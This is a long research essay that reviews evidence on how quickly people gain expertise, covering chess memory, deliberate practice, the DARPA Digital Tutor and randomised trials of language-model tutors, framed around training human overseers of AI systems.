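Neither curve allows for a slow start. Evans and colleagues found that an exponential curve with a delay built in fit best in a clear majority of the tasks they examined. In one task, people judge whether F + 9 = O, meaning whether O is nine letters after F. At first they count through the alphabet and get only a little faster. Then they begin to remember the answers, and their times can drop suddenly. Reviewing code is very different from alphabet sums, but if people learn it in a similar way, a disappointing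 test after the first few days is a poor guide to how they will do over the next few weeks.

### What a chess master has stored

*Perception in Chess* (Chase and Simon, 1973) compared a master, a good club player and a beginner. Each looked at a position for five seconds and then rebuilt it from memory. In a separate task, they copied a position that stayed in view. The researchers used the players' glances at the board and pauses in recall to infer which pieces they grouped together. With positions from the middle of real games, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly from memory, the club player 8 and the beginner 4. When the pieces were arranged at random, the master did no better than the others. Later experiments found that strong players keep a small part of their advantage on random boards.

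Masters use the same store of patterns to judge a position. Adriaan de Groot, whose experiments Chase and Simon built on, remarked that world champion Max Euwe understood more of a position after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes.

Computer simulations of chess memory led to the usual estimate that a master knows some 50,000 of these patterns, though critics think the number is too high. In one such model, learning each pattern takes about eight seconds, so learning 50,000 would take about 110 hours. In another article from 1973, *Skill in Chess*, Simon and Chase guessed that a master has spent between 10,000 and 50,000 hours looking at chess positions. These figures are all rough, but a hundredfold gap suggests that storing patterns takes very little of that time. A player also has to come across each pattern, learn what it means for the game and see it again before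 she forgets it. A good teacher can shorten the search for useful examples, so learners may be able to save more time than the slow progress of chess players suggests.

These patterns are of little use elsewhere. In 1980 Ericsson, Chase and Faloon described a student who practised remembering digits for about 230 hours. He went from remembering seven digits to nearly eighty, largely by turning them into running times, such as a good time for a mile. When the researchers read him letters instead, he could remember about six. This fits Sweller and colleagues' doubts about teaching general thinking skills, though an overseer who changes fields can still use any components the two fields share.

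### Practice, experience and years on the job

Anders Ericsson, the psychologist who ran the digit experiment, spent much of his career arguing that people become experts through deliberate practice, not through experience alone. Deliberate practice means repeating exercises that target a particular weakness, usually ones chosen by a teacher, and getting feedback. Ericsson (2006) contrasts this with the traditional view, which credits experience and innate talent. Koedinger and colleagues note that he put the time to reach a high level of expertise at about 10,000 hours and said nobody had found a substantial exception. They add that most evidence in this debate comes from small groups of people who estimated how much they had practiced.

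Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald (2014), in *Deliberate Practice and Performance in Music, Games, Sports, Education, and Professions*, pooled 88 studies of practice and performance. Differences in practice explained 26% of the variation in performance in games, 21% in music, 18% in sport, 4% in education and less than 1% in the professions. Ericsson replied that many of the activities they had counted were not deliberate practice. The percentage would also be low if everyone in a job had practiced about the same amount, even if they all needed that practice to do the job well.

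But Macnamara and colleagues also found that practice explained 24% of the variation in performance in highly predictable activities, such as running, and only 4% in unpredictable ones, such as handling an emergency in an aircraft. Judging the work of a new AI system is probably closer to the unpredictable activities.

An overseer doesn't have to become a world champion, so the time people take to reach ordinary professional competence is a better guide. The US Foreign Service Institute, which teaches languages to American diplomats, allows 600 to 750 class hours, or 24 to 30 weeks, for an English speaker to reach professional working proficiency in Spanish. It allows 2,200 hours, or 88 weeks, to reach the same level in Arabic, Japanese or Mandarin. The student of Spanish has a head start because thousands of Spanish words resemble English ones.

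Ward and colleagues (2014) used British training records to measure how long doctors take to learn colonoscopy, in which they guide a camera through the large bowel. Trainees reached a 90% completion rate after 233 procedures, which would take most of a year at five a week. Trainee taxi drivers in London, who have to memorise the city's streets, need three or four years. Woollett and Maguire (2011) followed 79 of them, and only 39 qualified.

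Figures like these usually leave out the people who gave up, so they make the results look better than they were. But they also reflect how institutions happened to organise the training, and in some courses computers have since taught people in weeks what used to take years of experience to learn.

### Whether an overseer can learn from experience

Years on the job teach people to judge well only in some kinds of work. Daniel Kahneman had studied errors in expert judgement, and Gary Klein had studied how firefighters and nurses get difficult decisions right. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they tried to find out where they disagreed and found that they mostly agreed. Both thought that an expert's intuition deserves trust if the situation offers regular cues to what will happen, and if the expert has had long practice with prompt, clear feedback to learn them. A fire commander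 who senses that a floor is about to collapse meets both conditions. A stock picker may have decades of practice, but the market offers few cues that stay reliable. Kahneman and Klein also warned that experts can feel just as confident when the conditions do not hold.

Overseers get the feedback they need on some decisions but not on others. If a reviewer approves a change and the program crashes that afternoon, she learns that she made a mistake. If she approves a change with a subtle security hole, she may find out a year later, after she has forgotten the code, or never. If she wrongly rejects a good change, nobody runs it, so she doesn't discover her mistake. The delay is longest in safety research, where a person who judges whether an AI will behave well when the stakes are real may not find out until the AI is in that situation.

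The cues are unreliable too. A reviewer might learn over several months that one model's bad code tends to have vague comments, but the next model may write excellent comments on bad code. Training the next model on her ratings could cause that change, as the experiment by Wen and colleagues suggests.

Kahneman and Klein retell a story about an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and he was nearly always right because he infected them by not washing his hands between patients. An overseer whose ratings train a model risks making the same mistake. The work improves by her standards after every round because the model is trained to meet them, but she could take the improvement as evidence that her standards are good.

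Organisations can create feedback where the job doesn't provide it. Airports insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans of real luggage and immediately tell the screener whether she caught them. Developers could likewise plant errors in AI-written work, or have overseers practise on old problems whose answers are now known. A new overseer could then make many attempts in a short time and get an answer after each one. But somebody has to know where the errors are, so this practice covers only the kinds of error that people or their tools can already find. That may be enough for work that a machine can check, such as a formal proof. When no person or machine can yet tell good work from bad, more practice will make an overseer faster and more confident, but she can't tell whether she is getting better.

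## Tutoring systems and accelerated courses before language models

A private tutor can correct a student's mistakes as she makes them and choose each new problem to suit her. In 1984 the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom reported that the average tutored student scored two standard deviations above the average student in an ordinary class, which is the 98th percentile of that class. Bloom challenged researchers to find other methods that worked as well, and they have compared teaching software with his result ever since.

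The 2 SD figure comes from two studies by Bloom's graduate students. Kulik and Fletcher (2016), in *Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, point out that neither study tested tutoring by itself. The tutored students also followed mastery learning, in which students have to do well on a test of one unit before they start the next. Students who used mastery learning without tutors scored 1.2 SD higher than the ordinary class, so the tutors added only 0.8 SD.

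Later reviews found gains much closer to 0.8 SD than to 2 SD. In 2011, VanLehn reviewed ten studies of human tutoring and found a median gain of 0.79 SD. Four other reviews, three of them about pupils tutoring other pupils, found average gains of 0.30 to 0.60 SD. By these figures, a human tutor moves the average student to between the 62nd and 79th percentile.

### What tutoring software does

VanLehn also found that one kind of intelligent tutoring system raised scores by 0.76 SD, almost as much as human tutors. These systems help students while they are still working on a problem, whereas older teaching programs respond only to the finished answer. Reviews usually find that the older programs raise scores by about a third of an SD.

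Suppose a student solving 3x + 5 = 20 begins by writing 3x = 25. An older program would wait for her final answer and mark it wrong. An intelligent tutoring system compares her first step with its store of correct steps and common mistakes, and identifies that she added 5 instead of subtracting it. It might then ask how she could remove the 5 from the left side. When she has finished, it gives her another problem that needs the same step, because she can't do it reliably yet.

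To do this, the software needs a model of the subject as well as one of the student. Someone has to build the subject model in advance by working out how experts solve the problems. That is fairly easy for school algebra, but much harder for a subject on which experts disagree.

### Why reviews of tutoring software disagree

Kulik and Fletcher pooled 50 evaluations that compared intelligent tutoring systems with conventional teaching. The median gain was 0.66 SD, enough to take the average student to the 75th percentile. Kulik and Fletcher also summarise a 2014 review by Ma and colleagues, which found an average of 0.43 SD across 107 comparisons. But *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper, 2013) pooled 34 samples of schoolchildren learning mathematics and found average effects of only 0.01 to 0.09 SD.

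Much of this disagreement comes from the choice of test. In Kulik and Fletcher's collection, the average gain was 0.73 SD when the people running the course or the study wrote the test, and 0.13 SD when they used a standardised one. The pattern is clearest for Cognitive Tutor, a mathematics program that more than 2,600 American schools were using by 2010. Across 15 studies, it raised scores on locally written tests by 0.76 SD and scores on standardised tests by 0.12 SD. One early study used both kinds of test and found gains of 0.99 SD on the local test and 0.36 SD on the standardised one.

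A locally written test concentrates on what the software taught, so it is more likely to show a gain. A standardised test also covers other material, and its multiple-choice questions may miss real improvement in problem solving. An overseer who trains on the kind of work she will later judge can hope for something like the larger gain found on local tests, but the smaller gain found on standardised tests is a safer guess if the next AI system gives her a different kind of work.

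Large studies also found smaller gains than small ones (0.30 against 0.78 SD). The main reason seems to be that large studies mostly used standardised tests, not that small studies with disappointing results went unpublished, as is often the case. When Kulik and Fletcher compared studies that used the same kind of test, the number of students made no detectable difference to the gains.

The size of the gain also depends on what the comparison group was doing. Kulik and Fletcher summarise a second review by Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper, which covered college students. Students who used tutoring systems scored 0.86 SD higher than students who got no teaching, 0.37 SD higher than students in conventional classes, and 0.25 SD lower than students with human tutors.

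In six further reports, the comparison students read the explanations that the software would have given, or watched recordings of other students' sessions. The software's average advantage fell to 0.18 SD. This suggests that a good explanation provides much of the benefit, whether or not the student can respond to it. All six reports tested systems that break each step into smaller ones, but a weakness in such systems is a less likely reason for the drop, because they did as well as the rest when researchers compared them with ordinary teaching (0.63 against 0.60 SD).

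Course length may also matter. Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper found larger effects in courses that lasted less than a school year. They also found that low achievers gained less than other students, so software may not help weaker students catch up.

### The Digital Tutor

Two results in Kulik and Fletcher's collection, 1.97 and 3.18 SD, are far larger than the rest. Both come from the Digital Tutor, a course that DARPA, the US military's research agency, commissioned to train Navy recruits to run ships' computer networks. DARPA wanted the course to give recruits the equivalent of years of experience in 16 weeks, the time the Navy already allowed for basic training in the job.

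*Accelerating Development of Expertise* (Fletcher and Morrison, 2014) describes how the project began with human tutors. The developers looked for people who were expert in one part of the subject and good at teaching a single student. They auditioned candidates in half-hour lessons and chose 24. These experts taught almost all of a 16-week course to a small group of sailors, mostly one to one, while the developers recorded every session. Finding the experts and running this course took about half the budget.

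The experts then worked with software engineers to turn the recordings into a program. Lepper and Newkirk (2017) write in *Digital Tutor Veterans Pilot Program* that the course covers "the five hundred core ideas" of running computer systems, a count that comes from the program's maker, Acuitus, where Newkirk works. A sailor spent about six hours a day with the program, or 480 hours in all, so the course introduced roughly one core idea per hour. Each idea must contain many of the small skills that Koedinger and colleagues counted, because the hour also included practice.

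The program explained an idea and then set a problem that used it. Students worked on real networks with the Navy's own software while the program tracked what they did. It asked them why something had worked or failed, and rarely gave a correct answer or a direct hint. If a student was stuck, it went back to things the student had already learned. It called a human instructor when it couldn't handle a conversation. Early problems took a few minutes, and later ones took up to forty.

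Students who finished a topic early got harder problems until the end of the week. They also had a good deal of human help in addition to the software. Every day ended with two hours of study in groups of about five, led by a Navy instructor, and an outside expert often joined the last session of the week.

### Sixteen weeks against nine years

In spring 2012, the Institute for Defense Analyses, a federally funded research centre, compared three groups of 12: people who had just finished the Digital Tutor's course, people who had finished a 35-week course of lectures and laboratory work, and technicians from the fleet with an average of 9.6 years' experience.

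The main test was two and a half days of repairing faults in teams of three, as technicians do on ships. In one sample problem, an officer complains that he isn't receiving email. An examiner has typed a command that makes the mail server send some of its data to the wrong address. The team has to trace the fault and delete the bad instruction. The examiners rated this problem very hard to solve, although they can create it with a one-line command and know the answer in advance.

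| | Digital Tutor, 16 weeks | Classroom course, 35 weeks | Fleet technicians, 9.6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score on written knowledge test | 272 | 164 | 132 |
| Faults repaired, out of those attempted | 104 of 140 | 33 of 87 | 52 of 100 |
| Attempts that left a harmful change behind | 14% | 33% | 41% |
| Interview score, from 0 to 5 | 2.65 | 2.11 | 1.93 |
| Share of points in security exercise | 44% | 45% | 69% |

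On the knowledge test, the tutor's graduates scored 3.11 SD higher than the fleet technicians and 3.54 SD higher than the classroom group. They also did better on repairs at every level of difficulty. They were the only group to attempt the hardest problems, and they solved three out of five.

The figures for harmful changes come from the same two evaluators' earlier report, Morrison and Fletcher (2012), *DARPA Digital Tutor*. These changes matter because technicians themselves introduce about a fifth of the faults that ships report. An overseer could do the same kind of damage by insisting on a bad correction. The evaluators later compared the teams' average rates of harmful changes and found no statistically significant differences among the three groups.

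The interviews clarify what "expert" means here. Three senior specialists questioned each person, and a score of 5 meant the person knew as much about a topic as they did. The tutor's graduates averaged 2.65, so the typical graduate was well below the examiners' level, although one with no earlier experience of computer networks scored 5 on three of the six topics.

The exception was security, where the tutor's graduates did no better than the classroom group and the fleet technicians did best. With only four teams in each group, the fleet's lead over the tutor's graduates could be chance, but fleet technicians had also done better on security than the human-tutored sailors in 2009. The expert who was supposed to teach security in the human-taught course had to return to his command soon after it began, and his last-minute replacements knew the subject less well and were weaker tutors. The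 developers therefore had no good tutoring to copy, and they taught much of this part through lectures.

The lack of an expert may not be the only reason the course failed in some areas. Its graduates also had no advantage on written questions about Unix, an operating system, although they led the fleet technicians by 6 SD on questions about routing data through a network. An average score doesn't show these differences, so anyone planning to use such a course should check its results on each topic.

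### How far to trust the result

The largest reported effects depend partly on how they were calculated. Fletcher and Morrison report that the tutor's graduates outperformed the fleet technicians at repairs by 4.19 standard deviations and the classroom group by 7.98. Morrison and Fletcher had earlier reported 0.85 and 1.13 for the same exercise.

The two reports divide the same gap by different standard deviations. In 2012 the evaluators used scores on single problems, which averaged 3.78 out of 5 for the tutored teams and 2.00 for the fleet teams. Teams tended to either solve a problem or fail, so these scores had a standard deviation of about 2.1 points, and the gap was only 0.85 SD. In 2014 they used each team's total score. The tutored teams averaged 132 points and the fleet teams 70, and the standard deviation within a group was only about 13 points, which gives a gap of 4.19 SD after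 a correction for small samples.

Neither figure measures how far a typical graduate was ahead of a typical technician, because the evaluators scored teams rather than individuals. An earlier trial, in November 2010, scored individuals. After seven weeks with the part of the tutor built by then, 20 sailors averaged 26.6 out of 75 points on a set of repairs, while 20 graduates of a 19-week classroom course averaged 5.7. The difference was 1.86 standard deviations, which is smaller than the later figures but still very large for research on teaching.

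It is also doubtful whether the 12 people in the final trial were typical. Morrison and Fletcher report that 26 of their classmates took the same knowledge test and scored 1.73 SD lower. The sailors took the test before the trial began, so the trial can't explain the gap. The only information in the report about how the 12 were chosen is that six came from each of two classes. In the classroom group, those who went on to the trial and those who didn't had almost the same scores.

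Even so, the classmates scored 2.00 SD higher than the fleet technicians and 1.21 SD higher than the classroom graduates in the trial. All 38 students combined led the fleet technicians by roughly 2.5 SD and the classroom group by roughly 1.75 SD. General ability doesn't explain this either, since the classroom group scored slightly higher on the armed forces' entrance test.

The knowledge test may have favoured the tutor. The evaluators collected questions from several sources, including the tutor's developer. They and a Navy command checked that every question was relevant to the job, but relevant questions can still match one course better than another. In April 2010, students who had spent four weeks with the tutor outscored Navy instructors in the subject by 1.32 SD, probably both because they had learned an extraordinary amount in a month and because the test suited what they had just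 studied.

The repairs are better evidence because they resemble the job. But the evaluators took them from faults that ships' technicians had been unable to fix and had reported to specialists on shore, so fleet technicians may do worse on them than on their daily work. The choice of problems can't explain why the classroom group did even worse, and the evaluators rated about a quarter of the problems as easy or very easy.

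The fleet technicians were also a less demanding standard than their years of experience suggest, because they did no better overall than people who had just finished 35 weeks of classes. On large ships, technicians often specialise and may hardly touch some parts of the subject for years. In their 2012 report, the evaluators called the technicians representative of people with their experience, but in their 2014 report they called them especially capable. The technicians' performance fits Ericsson's argument that years on the job don't by themselves produce expertise.

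Nobody tested how much the graduates remembered later. They took the knowledge test within days of finishing the course and did the repairs within about a month. The experiments by Cepeda and colleagues showed that scores soon after intensive study can be misleadingly high. The evaluators recommended a second test after 12 to 18 months.

DARPA paid for both the tutor and the 2012 evaluation, and Fletcher also co-wrote the review that includes its results. The controlled comparisons all come from one programme in one subject. The closest thing to a replication is the human-taught course that came before the software. Its 12 graduates scored 2.09 SD higher on a knowledge test than technicians with 7.2 years' experience. They also scored more points on repairs, though that difference wasn't statistically significant. On the questions shared by both trials, the software's graduates scored slightly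 higher than the human-taught ones, but that difference wasn't significant either.

These results are good evidence that an intensive course can bring beginners to the level of working technicians in four months, but weaker evidence of how far the graduates outperformed the technicians. They also suggest that the software taught no better than the people it was modeled on. Its advantage was that the Navy could repeat the course without hiring 24 experts each time.

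### The veterans who took the course

A later version of the course, lasting 18 to 20 weeks, prepared military veterans for civilian jobs. Most were unemployed, and few had experience in the field. The Department of Veterans Affairs put $5 million into a trial for 100 veterans, or about $50,000 each. Lepper and Newkirk report that 126 of the 129 people who eventually enrolled graduated, and that 95% of those who looked for work had a job within six months.

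The two accounts of the graduates' pay are inconsistent. For the first 97 graduates, Fletcher and Morrison report a median salary of $73,000 six months after the course, which they compare with the pay of a network administrator with three to five years' experience. Lepper and Newkirk report average starting pay of $54,500, rising to $73,400 about three years later. Their starting figure excludes bonuses and shares, which may explain some of the difference.

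The lower figure is still a large change for people who had mostly been out of work or on low pay. Graduates found work at more than fifty companies, many of which had different systems, so the course probably taught more than how to pass the Navy's test. But the outcome doesn't show how much of their success was due to the tutor, because there was no comparison group, Acuitus helped with applications and interviews, and employers judge more than technical knowledge.

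### Rare faults and distant submarines

An older military program, Sherlock, taught Air Force technicians to find faults in a test stand, a machine for checking aircraft electronics. Fletcher and Morrison report that 20 to 25 hours with Sherlock improved technicians' performance on difficult, rare faults about as much as four years on the job. Sherlock could present such faults one after another, while a technician may spend most of those four years on routine work and see a particular fault once or never. The result therefore doesn't mean that people learned everything about the job hundreds of times faster.

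A later version, Sherlock 2, had an effect of 0.85 SD in a study of 41 people at three air bases, according to Kulik and Fletcher. That is well above the median for tutoring systems but far below the Digital Tutor's results. A claim about years saved can sound much more impressive than an effect size, and the number of years depends heavily on how slowly people learn at work.

In a trial at sea, two days of training with a laptop version of IMAT, the Navy's sonar trainer, reportedly increased the area a submarine could effectively search by a factor of 10.5. The operators hadn't learned ten times as much, since if the searched area is a circle, for example, its radius has to grow only about 3.2 times to produce that increase. A modest improvement in judgement can be very valuable in some jobs, and that may include overseers who learn to catch one common and dangerous kind of error.

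### What the fast courses had in common

The Digital Tutor and Sherlock taught work that experts already knew how to do. The Digital Tutor's developers could find those experts, record them and ask which experiences had taught them most. The security exercise suggests what happens when there is no such expert.

Both programs also used realistic problems with known solutions. An instructor can deliberately create a fault in a computer network, and a student soon finds out whether her repair works. These are the conditions that Kahneman and Klein thought necessary for trustworthy intuition. The Navy's test designers could also draw on about 20,000 reports of real faults, so they didn't have to guess what would go wrong at sea.

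The sailors also had time to learn, because studying was their job. Six hours of tutoring and two hours of group study each day came to about 640 hours over 16 weeks, roughly what the Foreign Service Institute allows for learning Spanish. An overseer who has to approve an AI agent's work all day and can spare five hours a week would need about two and a half years to study for as long.

The course also has to be built, and for the Digital Tutor more than three years passed between the first human-taught lessons in January 2009 and the test of the complete software. Language models may shorten this time because they can hold the open-ended conversations that the Digital Tutor could not, but building a course still requires experts who know the answers.

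An organisation could meet these conditions for much of what overseers need to know, such as network security, statistics or the programming language an AI system uses. It could hire people who are good at the work, collect cases with known outcomes and give new overseers four months to study. But there are not 24 experts to record, or 20,000 solved cases to collect, on whether a new kind of AI system will behave well when the stakes are real.

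## Trials of language models as tutors

A chatbot can explain almost any subject on request, without experts and engineers first spending years building a course. But it will also do a learner's exercises if asked. Since 2023, researchers have run dozens of trials in which people study or practise with a language model and then take a test without it. These people learned more than those who studied without AI in some trials and less in others, and the average gain is small.

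### Thirty-five minutes with ChatGPT

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, tested a situation close to that of an overseer who must judge work in a new field the same day. They gave 211 students at Middlebury College in the United States up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or the gene-editing method CRISPR and write an essay of about 500 words on it. All the students got a short introductory text and could search the web. A random half could also use AI, through a ChatGPT account already open on their screens. Everyone then answered five multiple-choice questions without help. About a week later they came back for a test they had not been told to expect, in which they answered ten more questions and wrote a second essay, again without help.

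Students with AI access scored 0.28 SD higher than the others on the first test and 0.21 SD higher a week later. Graders also rated their unaided second essays 0.24 SD higher. Only about 70% of the students with access used the AI, and Contractor and Reyes estimate that the gain among those who did was 0.41 SD on the first test and 0.30 SD a week later.

These figures give a speed multiplier, which is learning per hour with AI divided by learning per hour without it. Students without AI improved by 1.02 SD during the session, from 31% to 56% correct, and AI access added 0.28 SD. Both groups studied for almost the same time, so the multiplier is (1.02 + 0.28) / 1.02, or about 1.3. A week later, students without AI had kept a gain of about 19 percentage points and AI access added 3.9 points, which makes the multiplier about 1.2. Both multipliers are rough because each test used different questions.

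The first test probably overstates the gain. More students in the AI group broke its rules, for instance by looking up answers, and the gain falls to 0.15 SD when those who later admitted this are excluded. Nobody broke the rules in the second session, but the difference in test scores that day could be due to chance (p = 0.068). An advantage of about 0.2 SD fits both tests.

Students who had not used AI in the experiment guessed that it would have raised their scores on the second test by 25.5 percentage points, more than six times the measured gain. Students who had had access guessed 3.0 points, which is close to the measured gain. A manager who has never tried to learn a subject with AI could similarly overestimate its benefit when planning how long overseers need to train.

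Contractor and Reyes compared their results with 14 other randomised trials. Each trial tested students without access to AI and compared those who had studied with it to those who had studied without it. The average gain from studying with AI was 0.19 SD (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29). Dental students in Wuhan who spent a week with ChatGPT and training videos scored 0.67 SD higher on a test of practical skill than those who had only the videos. Students in Nottingham who learned some Esperanto with ChatGPT did no better than those who learned without it.

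In another of the 14 trials, Kazemitabaar and colleagues taught programming to 69 beginners aged 10 to 17 and let some of them have an AI write code. Those with AI did 1.67 SD better during training, but no better on a test straight afterwards.

### AI tutors in schools

The longest trial ran for two school years in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. For *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) randomly chose which grades in each school would use Khan Academy, a website for practising mathematics, and its AI tutor, Khanmigo. Khanmigo gives hints and asks questions but does not supply answers. Pupils used both in the schools' existing daily sessions for those who had fallen behind. The other grades had their usual remedial teaching, which in 14 of the schools included other practice software.

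The programme raised mathematics scores by 0.06 to 0.08 SD over a school year. In the second year, the implied gain for a pupil who took part all year was 0.14 SD. Human tutoring programmes average about 0.3 SD. Oreopoulos and Low also found that pupils learned about as much per hour of practice as an earlier study, which Oreopoulos co-wrote, had estimated for Khan Academy without an AI tutor. The AI's own speed multiplier may therefore have been close to 1 in this setting.

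One likely reason is that pupils rarely wrote to the tutor. Almost all of them tried it, but the median pupil messaged it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were one- or two-word answers or clicks on a suggested prompt, and only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. In January 2026 Khan Academy made the tutor open automatically on each page, but this made no detectable difference to how often pupils wrote to it.

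Younger children used an AI reading platform even less. *Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) studied two American school districts that set aside time for it. Children working on their own averaged two to five minutes a week, and nearly half never used it. Human helpers who encouraged the children added one to four minutes but did not improve their reading scores.

Pupils used the AI much more in a trial in Sierra Leone, where it was part of the lesson. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) covers 48 classrooms whose teachers were trained to use Guided Learning, a Gemini feature that leads students through a problem. Half the classrooms then used it for part of their mathematics lessons over eight weeks. The teacher introduced the topic, pupils worked on it with Gemini in pairs, and the class discussed it afterwards. These pupils used Gemini for about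 15 hours on average and scored 0.258 SD higher than the others on a test that an outside organisation wrote and ran.

The confidence interval runs from 0.027 to 0.488, so the true gain could be very small or nearly twice the estimate. Google equates the gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of extra progress, assuming that pupils in poorer countries normally gain only about 0.15 to 0.22 SD in a year. Google's estimate of 0.016 SD per hour is more useful to a planner. At that rate, a gain of 1 SD over ordinary lessons would take about 60 hours, if the gain per hour stayed constant.

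Pupils who were already good at mathematics gained more. The benefit rose by 0.195 SD for each standard deviation that a pupil had scored above the average beforehand. Google developed the product and helped to run the trial, but it registered the analysis in advance. The trial cannot separate the effect of Gemini from that of the structured lessons built around it. Teachers in both groups had the same training, but only one group taught the new lessons.

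Google and the education company Eedi also tested LearnLM, a model Google had adapted for teaching, in five British secondary schools. When a pupil's answer revealed a misunderstanding, a text chat opened with a tutor the pupil was told was human. In some sessions LearnLM drafted the messages and an expert approved them before they were sent, and in others a human tutor wrote them. According to Oreopoulos and Low, pupils in the AI sessions did at least as well as those tutored by a human alone. The trial provides little evidence about how well an AI tutors without a supervisor, and an expert who has to check every message can't teach many overseers at once.

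### Why one Harvard lesson did so much better

Kestin and colleagues (2025) found a much larger gain among physics students at Harvard. Each student had one lesson in a well-designed active-learning class and another from an AI tutor built for the course, in random order. Students gained roughly twice as much from the AI lesson, which would be a speed multiplier of about 2 if the lessons took equally long. But students chose how long to spend with the tutor, so the multiplier is only approximate.

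Differences in testing explain part of the gap between the Harvard and Tennessee results. The Harvard students took a test immediately after a single lesson, while the Tennessee pupils took a general mathematics test at the end of each term. Older tutoring systems also had far better results on tests written for the course than on standardised ones.

The students also had to use the Harvard tutor, because it was the lesson, whereas most pupils in Tennessee could ignore Khanmigo and carry on with their exercises. The Harvard tutor's designers knew exactly what it would teach. Harvard students are also unusually well prepared, which may have helped if the pattern from Sierra Leone holds elsewhere. Nobody has tested how much each of these differences matters. For a subject it understands well, an organisation could copy the Harvard approach by building a tutor for a specific lesson and setting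 aside time for overseers to use it. This would be harder when the subject is a type of AI system that appeared last month.

### Better practice, worse exams

Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave about a thousand high school students in Turkey different kinds of help with mathematics practice. One group used GPT-4 as an ordinary chatbot. They scored 48% higher than students without AI during practice, but 17% lower on a later exam taken without AI. Another group used the same model with instructions to give teacher-designed hints instead of solutions. They scored 127% higher during practice, with no detectable loss on the exam.

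The 17% loss was modest. Contractor and Reyes convert it to 0.19 SD, which puts the average student in that group at about the 42nd percentile of those who practised alone. Students given hints solved more than twice as many practice problems correctly but ended up no better at mathematics, so their practice scores would have been a badly misleading measure of learning.

Liu and colleagues (2026) found a larger loss across trials with 1,222 people, who solved mathematical problems or answered questions about texts. AI help improved results at first, but once it was removed, the people who had used it did about 0.42 SD worse than those who had never had it, and gave up sooner. The loss was concentrated among those who had asked the AI for solutions.

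Part of the damage may come from studying less. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) used records from ALEKS, an online platform for practising mathematics. As Fan summarises the results, after ChatGPT appeared, students spent less time on problems that AI can easily solve. They later did worse on supervised tests of what they remembered, although their unsupervised scores rose. Other things also changed in those years, and four of the researchers work for the company that owns ALEKS. But Strömberg and colleagues found a similar pattern among secondary students in China, where the loss was mainly among those who finished their homework fastest. Students who used AI did as well in the exam as everyone else if they spent as long on their homework.

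Contractor and Reyes held study time almost constant, which may be why their result was positive. An overseer with a queue of decisions is more likely to spend the time AI saves her on the next decision.

### Working adults

None of the 14 trials that Contractor and Reyes averaged tested people at work. Only a few trials have done so, but they are more relevant to overseers, who are usually adults with a job to finish rather than students preparing for an exam.

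Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 software developers to complete tasks with a programming library they did not know. Those who used AI were not significantly faster, and they scored 17% lower on a quiz afterwards (the 0.74 SD loss mentioned earlier). Because the sample was small, the true loss could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3 SD, assuming the two groups were about the same size. Even a loss of 0.2 SD would be a bad result for an overseer who hoped to learn a library while reviewing code that uses it.

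Autor and colleagues (2026) ran a three-month experiment with patent lawyers. According to the trial's registration, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, the AI tool could draft and criticise patent claims, and the lawyers were to be trained in using it. Yao (2026) reports in *When the Scaffold Stays On* that AI improved the drafts that lawyers wrote with it. In a later task without AI, senior lawyers who had used the tool did better than senior lawyers who had not, but junior lawyers showed no such gain on average.

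The scores of junior lawyers who had worked with AI were more spread out than those of juniors who had worked without it, with more high scores and more low ones. Autor and colleagues suggest that AI sped up learning for some and replaced it for others. An organisation that trained junior overseers this way would need to test each person separately, because the average could stay the same while some of them got worse.

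One possible reason that experienced developers lost and experienced lawyers gained is that the developers were beginners with the library they were using, while the senior lawyers were working in their own field. A lawyer who has written hundreds of claims can see why a draft is better than her own, and may remember the difference. Someone who does not know the subject has little to compare the draft with. If this explanation is right, AI assistance will teach overseers most in the areas they already understand. The two trials also differ in length and in the training people had, which could also explain the different results.

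Other studies of workers also disagree. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that when a call centre's AI assistant stopped working, agents who had been using it still handled chats faster than before they had it, which suggests they had learned from its advice. Cruces and colleagues found that adults with less education kept some of their gains on a later task without AI, so the benefit does not always go to people who start ahead.

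Budzyń and colleagues compared doctors' colonoscopy results before and after their clinics introduced an AI that marks suspicious growths on the screen. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of those they did without it afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, and the AI was not a language model. However, the doctors' task is close to an overseer's, because the AI pointed out problems that they would otherwise have practised finding.

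### Does it matter who does the thinking?

Researchers often explain these mixed results by saying that people learn when the AI explains things to them and they do the work, but not when they delegate the work to it. Contractor and Reyes turn this idea into a simple economic model. In their model, an AI tutor makes each minute of reading more productive, while an AI writer produces a good essay whether or not the student understands the topic, so she has less reason to read or write. Whether AI raises or lowers learning depends on which effect is larger.

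They also read the students' conversations with ChatGPT and grouped the students by how they used it. The table shows the difference, in standard deviations, between each group's scores and those of students who had no AI.

| | Asked for explanations | Did both | Had AI do the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI users | 61% | 27% | 9% |
| Essay written with AI available | +0.09 | +0.89 | +1.50 |
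| Test on the same day | +0.34 | +0.58 | +0.29 |
| Test a week later | +0.24 | +0.28 | −0.24 |
| Essay written a week later | +0.23 | +0.25 | −0.14 |

The students who handed in the best essays on the first day showed no benefit from it a week later. But only seven students had the AI do all the work, and they chose to do so. They may already have been less interested in the topic, in which case they would have learned less without AI too. The same problem affects Shen and Tamkin's finding that developers who asked for explanations still learned the library, and Liu and colleagues' finding that people who asked for hints did 0.29 standard deviations better later than those who asked for answers.

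The better evidence comes from six experiments in which researchers randomly gave people different ways of using the same AI. Four found that steering people towards doing more of the work improved their later scores:

- Bastani and colleagues' version with hints led to exam scores 0.18 SD higher than the ordinary chatbot.
- Gallegos gave students written advice on how to use AI, which added 0.22 SD.
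- Kreijkes and colleagues had pupils take notes while they used it, for a gain of 0.13 to 0.14 SD.
- Hou and colleagues gave engineering students a structured series of prompts, and their scores rose by 0.78 SD.

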